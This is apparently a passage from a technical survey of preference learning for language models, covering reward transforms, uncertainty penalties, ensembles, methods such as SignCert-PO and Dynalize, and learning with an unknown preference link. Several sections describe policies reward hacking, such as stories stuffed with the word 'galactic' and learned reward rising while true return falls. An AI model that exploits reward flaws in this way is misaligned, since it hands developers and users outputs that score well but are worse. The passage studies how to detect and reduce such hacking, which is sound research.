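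When training averages over prompts, a transform can also help by shifting effort from prompts that the policy already answers well to those it answers badly. When Wang and colleagues compared policies with similar KL divergence, the log-sigmoid policy gave fewer answers with very low or very high rewards. It also relied less on lists and on advice to consult a professional, both of which the reward models favoured.

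### Lowering rewards where the model is uncertain

Ranking the faulty answer below the good one requires information that isn't in the reward itself. One source is disagreement between several reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares three ways of combining them: the average, the lowest reward, and the average minus λ times the variance. Suppose three models score the faulty answer 8, 8 and 1, and all give the good answer 3. The faulty answer's average is 5.7, so it still ranks first. Its lowest reward is 1, and the variance penalty with λ = 0.5 reduces its average to 0.2, so either of these methods ranks it below the good answer. If all three models give the faulty answer 8, it scores 8 under every method and still ranks first.

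In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) train a single reward model to estimate its own uncertainty by outputting a mean and a standard deviation for each answer. The predicted preference is the logistic link averaged over the resulting normal distribution of reward gaps. During PPO, they subtract λ times an uncertainty score from the reward. The score measures how much the answer's reward distribution overlaps with those of up to 10,000 earlier answers. Measured by a separate reward model trained on other data, hacking began after about 3,000 steps, compared with 1,500 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. An ensemble of five models delayed it only slightly.

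A weakness of the overlap score is that an answer with an absurdly high reward counts as certain unless the model also gives it a wide distribution. Two distributions with a standard deviation of 1 overlap completely if their means are equal, but the score falls to 0.14 when the means are 4 apart and to 0.0003 when they are 8 apart. If the high-reward answer had a standard deviation of 5 instead, the score at a distance of 8 would be 0.34.

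Pan and colleagues reduce the weight of uncertain answers in GRPO instead of lowering their rewards. Their model predicts a range for each reward, and the weight is

signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)

where the noise variance comes from the width of the range. In their example, this would bring the weight of the repetitive answer close to zero. Their experiments show that the reward model's predictions are more accurate where its ranges are narrow, but they don't train a policy with these weights.

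Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask how far the last layer of the reward model would have to change before an answer moved from above the group's average to below it, or the reverse. Their method, SignCert-PO, gives less weight to answers that need only a small change, and reverses the update for the most fragile ones. They compared it with several other methods, using a stronger model as the judge. The figures are win rates against reference answers:

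| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 21% | 67% | 27% |
| Ensemble with variance penalty | 6% | 60% | 38% |
| BSPO, which changes how the reward model is trained | 40% | 78% | 31% |
| AdvPO, which assumes pessimistic rewards | 47% | 58% | 36% |
| SignCert-PO | 60% | 66% | 49% |

No method did best in every setting, and the ensemble did worse than no correction on both sets of summaries. The ensemble used three smaller reward models to keep the total size comparable, which may have put it at a disadvantage. The researchers chose every method's settings using the judge's win rates, which a developer with only the learned reward couldn't do. With β = 0.001, SignCert-PO collapsed just as uncorrected training did, so it still needs a KL penalty.

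Uncertainty estimates can miss errors that the reward model makes confidently. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, look for such errors in the policy's answers instead. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with Bradley-Terry reward models for counselling and creative writing. By the end of training on the raw reward, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. In their method, Dynalize, a second language model reads a sample of answers every five steps and describes any suspicious habit that the reward model seems to reward. A judge model then subtracts 0.5 from an answer's reward for each listed habit found in the answer.

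These penalties can change the ranking, and they improved both the best checkpoint and the last one. On the counselling benchmark, the best score rose from 3.69 to 3.92 and the final score from 3.37 to 3.80. On creative writing, the best score rose from 58.9 to 62.1 and the final score from 54.8 to 60.5. Retraining the reward model on the habits Dynalize found did not stop the policy from exploiting that model.

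## Learning when the link is unknown

A developer who doesn't trust any particular link can assume only that F increases with the reward gap, satisfies F(−d) = 1 − F(d) and is the same for every pair. With enough votes on a pair, the developer still learns which answer has the higher reward, because that answer gets more than half of the votes.

Knowing the exact link adds little if the goal is only to rank the answers. *Approximate Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) shows that knowing the link saves few comparisons for most sets of scores, as long as no preference is close to unanimous. Best-of-n sampling also depends only on the order, because it picks the top-scoring answer however the scores are spaced.

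The best policy under a KL limit also depends on the spacing between rewards. Suppose the reference policy gives three answers equally often, and the trained policy may have a KL divergence of at most 0.2 from it. If the rewards are 2, 1 and 0, the best policy gives the answers 61.8%, 26.7% and 11.5% of the time. If the rewards are 2, 1.9 and 0, their order is the same, but the percentages become 48.7%, 44.2% and 7.1%. Multiplying every reward by ten changes neither policy, because the β that meets the KL limit also rises tenfold. A developer who sets a KL limit instead of β therefore needs to know the rewards only up to a positive scale factor.

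### Measuring gaps with chains of answers

Votes on isolated pairs don't determine the link, so they don't determine the spacing between rewards either. Suppose each of three prompts has only two possible answers, and the better answers get 60%, 75% and 90% of the votes. Reward gaps of 1, 2 and 3 fit these shares under one increasing link, and gaps of 1, 10 and 100 fit them under another.

A third answer to the same prompt removes this freedom, because gaps add up. If 75% of people prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, the two gaps are equal under any link. Call each of them one unit. A is then two units above C, and votes between A and C show how high the link is at two units. More answers extend the ruler, and an answer that loses to A as often as it beats B marks half a unit. The table shows what a developer would find at the far end of the ruler if people chose according to various links:

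| Number of 75% steps | Cauchy | Laplace | Logistic | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85.2% | 87.5% | 90.0% | 91.1% |
| 3 | 89.8% | 93.8% | 96.4% | 97.8% |
| 6 | 94.7% | 99.2% | 99.86% | 99.997% |

*Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, by Nathan Kallus, proves that such chains can determine the spacing completely. Suppose that two sets of gaps both explain the votes, each with its own link. Some increasing function m then converts the first set into the second. If u is the gap from A to B and v is the gap from B to C, both sets can be additive only if

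m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v)

An increasing function that satisfies this throughout an interval around zero must be a straight line through zero, so the two sets differ only in their unit. The proof requires that, for every gap u in the range and every small enough v, there are three answers with those gaps, and that the data-collection process can produce all three pairs. No prompt has to appear with all three pairs in the actual dataset if the model can apply what it learns from one prompt to others.

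*Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) identifies an unknown link with a "special regressor", a measured quantity that shifts the comparison independently of the noise. Price could play this role in a choice between two products. A researcher could trace out the link by raising one product's price in steps and recording the share of buyers who choose it at each price. Language-model answers don't have prices, so a developer would have to add a similar quantity to the comparison.

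### Learning only the order

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank answers in the same order as the true reward, which they call order consistency. They assume that an annotator's probability of picking the better answer rises from one half towards one as the reward gap grows. The logistic and normal links satisfy this assumption, as do many others.

They prove that a reward model that agrees with the annotators often enough must usually agree with the true order too. But the theorem requires more than 85% agreement, and no model can reach that on new comparisons if the annotators pick the worse answer 30% of the time. A simpler argument covers noisy annotators. Since these annotators still pick the better answer more often than not on every pair, no ranking agrees with them more often, on average, than the true one. A flexible enough model that maximises agreement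 will therefore find the true order given enough data.

This allows a simpler way to train a reward model. Sun and colleagues label every winning answer 1 and every losing answer 0, ignore the pairing, and train an ordinary classifier to predict the label. They use the log-odds of its prediction as the reward. Any standard classifier works, including decision trees, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss needs a model that scores both answers together.

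The classifier's rewards preserve the order of answers that face the same opponents, but they distort the gaps between them. Suppose the Bradley-Terry model holds, and half of the opponents have a reward of 0 and half have a reward of 4. Answers with true rewards of 0, 4 and 8 win 26%, 74% and 99% of their comparisons. The log-odds of these win rates are 2.1 and 3.6 apart, although the true gaps are both 4.

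Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs. They used six language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without fine-tuning) to answer prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. Published reward models labelled the answers in place of annotators, and between 5% and 38% of the labels were wrong. They trained a Bradley-Terry network, a classifier with the same kind of network and a tree-based classifier, then tested each by using it to pick the best of 500 answers to new prompts.

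The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry network, except when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. Their performance fell less as the labels got noisier, and they stayed ahead with anything from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. These results are little evidence of what happens when the link is wrong, because the simulated annotators chose according to the logistic link, so the Bradley-Terry model was correct throughout. Best-of-500 selection also ignores the spacing between rewards, which the classifier would be expected to estimate less well.

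The same experiments tested comparisons between answers to different prompts. Such answers tend to differ more in reward, so annotators label more of the pairs correctly. Reward models trained on these comparisons did better, especially when the two answers to each prompt were alike. The paper also concludes that annotators should compare answers with similar rewards, which seems to conflict with this result but serves a different aim. Votes on a close pair measure that pair's reward gap most precisely, while a reward model has to learn how much each feature of an answer affects the reward. For a single feature under the logistic link, the most informative comparison has a gap of 2.4, where 92% of people agree.

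### Fitting the link along with the policy

Kallus keeps the aim of finding the best policy within a KL budget. As in DPO, the reward gap between two answers equals βρ, where ρ is now the log-ratio gap under the optimal policy. The chance that a person prefers A to B is therefore

F(βρ) = G(ρ)

where G is an unknown increasing curve that absorbs both the link and β. Economists call this a single-index model, because the prompt and the two answers affect the vote only through one number, ρ. Every candidate policy implies a value of ρ for every pair in the data. DPO looks for the policy whose values best fit the votes through a logistic curve. Kallus proposes three methods that leave the curve open.

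Profiled SPO (PSPO) sorts the comparisons by ρ and fits the best curve that never decreases. If four equal groups of comparisons, in order of ρ, have shares of 55%, 70%, 60% and 90%, the fitted curve merges the middle two at 65%. PSPO then selects the policy whose curve fits the votes best.

Orthogonalised SPO (OSPO) estimates the curve by averaging the votes on comparisons with similar values of ρ, leaving out the vote being predicted. By design, small errors in this curve have little effect on the policy, because the effect depends on the square of the error. The curve can slope downwards, so a policy with every preference reversed would fit equally well, and a final check against the votes corrects the sign.

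Ranking SPO (RSPO) doesn't estimate a curve. It takes two comparisons at a time and calculates ρ for each winner against its loser. The aim is for the sum of the two values to be positive. Values of 3 and −1 meet this aim, even though the policy disagrees with the second vote, because the disagreement is on the smaller gap. Values of 1 and −3 don't. The votes thus carry information about the size of gaps, since people should contradict the policy mostly on close pairs. The practical version minimises

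ln(1 + exp(−(ρ₁ + ρ₂)))

which is the DPO loss applied to pairs of comparisons. All three methods end by stretching or shrinking the policy's log-ratios until its KL divergence meets the budget.

Kallus proves that PSPO approaches the optimal policy as the data grow, but does not show how fast. With n comparisons and a simple class of policies, the error bounds for OSPO and RSPO shrink roughly as 1/√n, if the estimated curve in OSPO is accurate enough. For one richer class, the bounds shrink as n^(−1/4) for OSPO and n^(−1/12) for RSPO. Halving the bound for this class takes 16 times as much data with OSPO and 4,096 times as much with RSPO.

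These results require strong assumptions. The class of policies must contain the optimal one. If it doesn't, each method converges on its own best approximation, which may fit the votes well and still be a poor policy. The log-ratio gaps must be bounded, and the rates also require the link's slope to stay above a positive minimum. The slope condition rules out unanimous preferences, and the guarantees weaken as preferences approach unanimity. The data must also cover every pair that the reference policy could produce, which holds if both answers are sampled independently from it.

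Learning an unknown link also requires all pairs to share the same one. If the noise varies from pair to pair, and the developer knows only that the better answer wins more than half the time, the votes determine little beyond the order of the answers. Pooling votes from people with different preferences can also break the assumption of a shared link.

### Tests with a misspecified link

Kallus tested the methods on simulated votes from a mixture of two logistic curves, one shifted left by s and the other right by s. Such a link would arise if people favoured whichever answer came first and the order was random. At s = 0, the link is logistic. At s = 1.5, the largest shift in the synthetic test, it is nearly flat in the middle, so a reward gap of 0.5 gives the better answer 51% of the votes, while a gap of 1.5 gives it 75%. Converting these shares to log-odds makes the second gap look 31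 times as large as the first, when it is only three times as large.

In the synthetic test, the policy was a small neural network that chose among ten actions after seeing 20 random numbers. Kallus ran the experiment 1,000 times, each with 1,000 comparisons and a KL budget of 0.2. All the methods did well at s = 0. As s grew, DPO got steadily worse. RSPO did better than DPO at small shifts but also declined, probably because its practical version still uses a logistic loss. OSPO earned the highest rewards at every shift, while PSPO earned less but stayed roughly level.

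The second test used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and 5,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, each with two answers. A 1.7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true rewards, and the shifted link turned the reward gaps into votes. At a KL divergence of 0.5, the methods again did about equally well with a logistic link, and DPO fell behind as the shift increased. This time RSPO was the most stable of the new methods, while PSPO and OSPO gave noisy results.

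The Qwen3 evidence is limited. Each training run took 100 steps of four comparisons, so it used only 400 of the 5,000 comparisons. Kallus repeated the experiment four times, scored answers to 64 of the training prompts, and advises reading the results qualitatively. The PSPO and OSPO runs also mixed 5% of a logistic curve into the fitted link to keep training stable.

In both tests, the link is unusual near an even split. Far beyond the shift, dissent falls exponentially at the same rate as under the unshifted logistic link. The results therefore show that a flexible link can help when people barely respond to small differences, but not whether it helps with Cauchy or normal noise, where the link differs from the logistic link mainly in near-unanimous preferences.

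### Following the majority vote

Another approach improves the policy in small steps without estimating rewards. Zhang and Ying's algorithm, ZPG, is a zeroth-order method, which means it estimates a gradient by trying out changes instead of differentiating. It adds a small random change to the policy's weights, and judges compare behaviour from the old and new policies. ZPG then uses the inverse of the link to convert the share of votes into a difference in value, and moves the weights in proportion to that difference.

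*Sign-SZPO*, a later paper by the same researchers, drops the conversion. If the majority prefers the new policy, the weights move in the direction of the random change, and otherwise they move the opposite way. The size of the majority doesn't matter, so the algorithm doesn't need the link. A single step may not help, but a change that improves the policy tends to point the same way as the true gradient, so the steps improve the policy on average.

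However, the majority can be wrong about which policy has the higher average value. Suppose the old policy always earns 0, while the new one earns 1 in 90% of attempts and −20 in the rest. The new policy averages −1.1, but with a logistic link it gets 66% of the votes when judges compare single attempts. If judges compared the average of 100 attempts from each policy, it would get only about a quarter of the votes. In the theory, judges can therefore compare batches of attempts, and the error bound shrinks as the batches grow. The paper acknowledges that people may not be able to add up the value of a large batch accurately.

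The final convergence bound involves only the link's slope at zero, because a small change to the weights usually leaves the two policies almost equally good. The link's tails, which cover large differences in reward, hardly matter. But the bound guarantees only that the algorithm approaches a point where the gradient is near zero, which may not be the best policy. The bound also grows with the square root of the number of weights. The policies in the experiments had roughly 5,000 weights. For a model with a billion weights and the same amount of data, the bound would be about 450 times as large.

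The experiments trained two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, starting from policies that imitated an expert. Simulated judges chose by either a logistic or a linear link (the uniform-noise link). DPO, ZPG and the method with a separate reward model always assumed a logistic link. Evolution strategies, which keep whichever random variant the judges prefer, assumed none. The table gives the average final return over 50 runs:

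| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model and PPO | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Evolution strategies | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |

When the true link was linear, ZPG lost 388 points on HalfCheetah and 248 on Hopper, while Sign-SZPO lost fewer than 50 on each. *Sign-SZPO* attributes the difference to ZPG's use of the wrong link, but that may be only part of the explanation. Evolution strategies lost 415 points on Hopper without assuming any link, so the linear judges' votes may have been less useful there. The experiments also used a single comparison for each update. If that comparison yields one vote, ZPG can infer only one of two values, equal in size and opposite in sign. It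 then differs from Sign-SZPO only in step size, so better tuning might remove the difference in performance.

The reward-model results also show that a correct link does not prevent reward hacking. Even with logistic judges, the learned reward kept rising while the true return fell below that of the starting policy.

*Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles* (2026) goes further and defines the best option by the preference relation itself, without assuming an underlying reward. But a developer using a KL penalty has to weigh the size of an improvement against the divergence from the reference policy, and the direction of a preference doesn't give that size.

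### Too few dissenting votes

Nearly unanimous votes contain little information about the size of a reward gap, and no estimator can make up for that. Under a known logistic link, estimating a gap with a standard error of 0.5 takes 16 votes if people are evenly split, about 4,000 if 99.9% agree and about 40,000 if 99.99% agree.

Large reward gaps are harder to estimate when the link is unknown, because the same few dissenting votes must determine both the gaps and the curve. In PSPO, if everyone agrees on the comparisons with the largest values of ρ, the fitted curve reaches 100% there and stays flat. Widening those gaps further doesn't change the fit, so the data don't determine their size. A logistic loss would keep widening them, but the increase would come from the assumed curve rather than the data.

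Comparing intermediate answers can help estimate a large reward gap. Under the logistic link, six steps, each with a 75% preference for the better answer, add up to a gap of 6.6. With 1,000 votes on each step, the standard error of the total is 0.18, compared with 0.35 for 6,000 votes on the two end answers. This method still assumes a single reward scale and constant noise. To learn the link's value at a gap that large, the developer would also need votes on the end pair.

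A learner that chooses its own comparisons can often avoid the flat part of the link. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, study a learner that repeatedly picks two options and sees which one wins. Earlier bounds on its losses grow with a constant that reflects the link's curvature and can be arbitrarily large. Their bound avoids the unfavourable dependence on that constant, and they conclude that preferences can be as statistically efficient as direct observations of reward. This may be because a good learner soon compares strong options with each other, and those votes are close. The result assumes the Bradley-Terry model and concerns finding a good option, which doesn't require measuring how much worse the bad ones are.

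### Evidence from human judges

Sun and colleagues, Kallus and *Sign-SZPO* all used simulated judges in their experiments. This let them measure success against a known reward, and it let Kallus and *Sign-SZPO* change only the link. Experiments with simulated judges can't show which link people follow, or whether people follow a single link at all.

Real human votes don't settle this either. A logistic link came close to fitting Xing's Chatbot Arena votes, and the logistic, normal and Laplace links fitted the older data that Yellott discussed about equally well. Neither dataset provides much evidence about preferences shared by 99.9% of people.

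RSPO makes it fairly simple to test whether a learned link would improve a language model trained on human votes, because its loss differs from DPO's only in combining comparisons two at a time. A developer could train one model with each loss on the same human labels, bring both to the same KL divergence and ask new judges to compare their answers.
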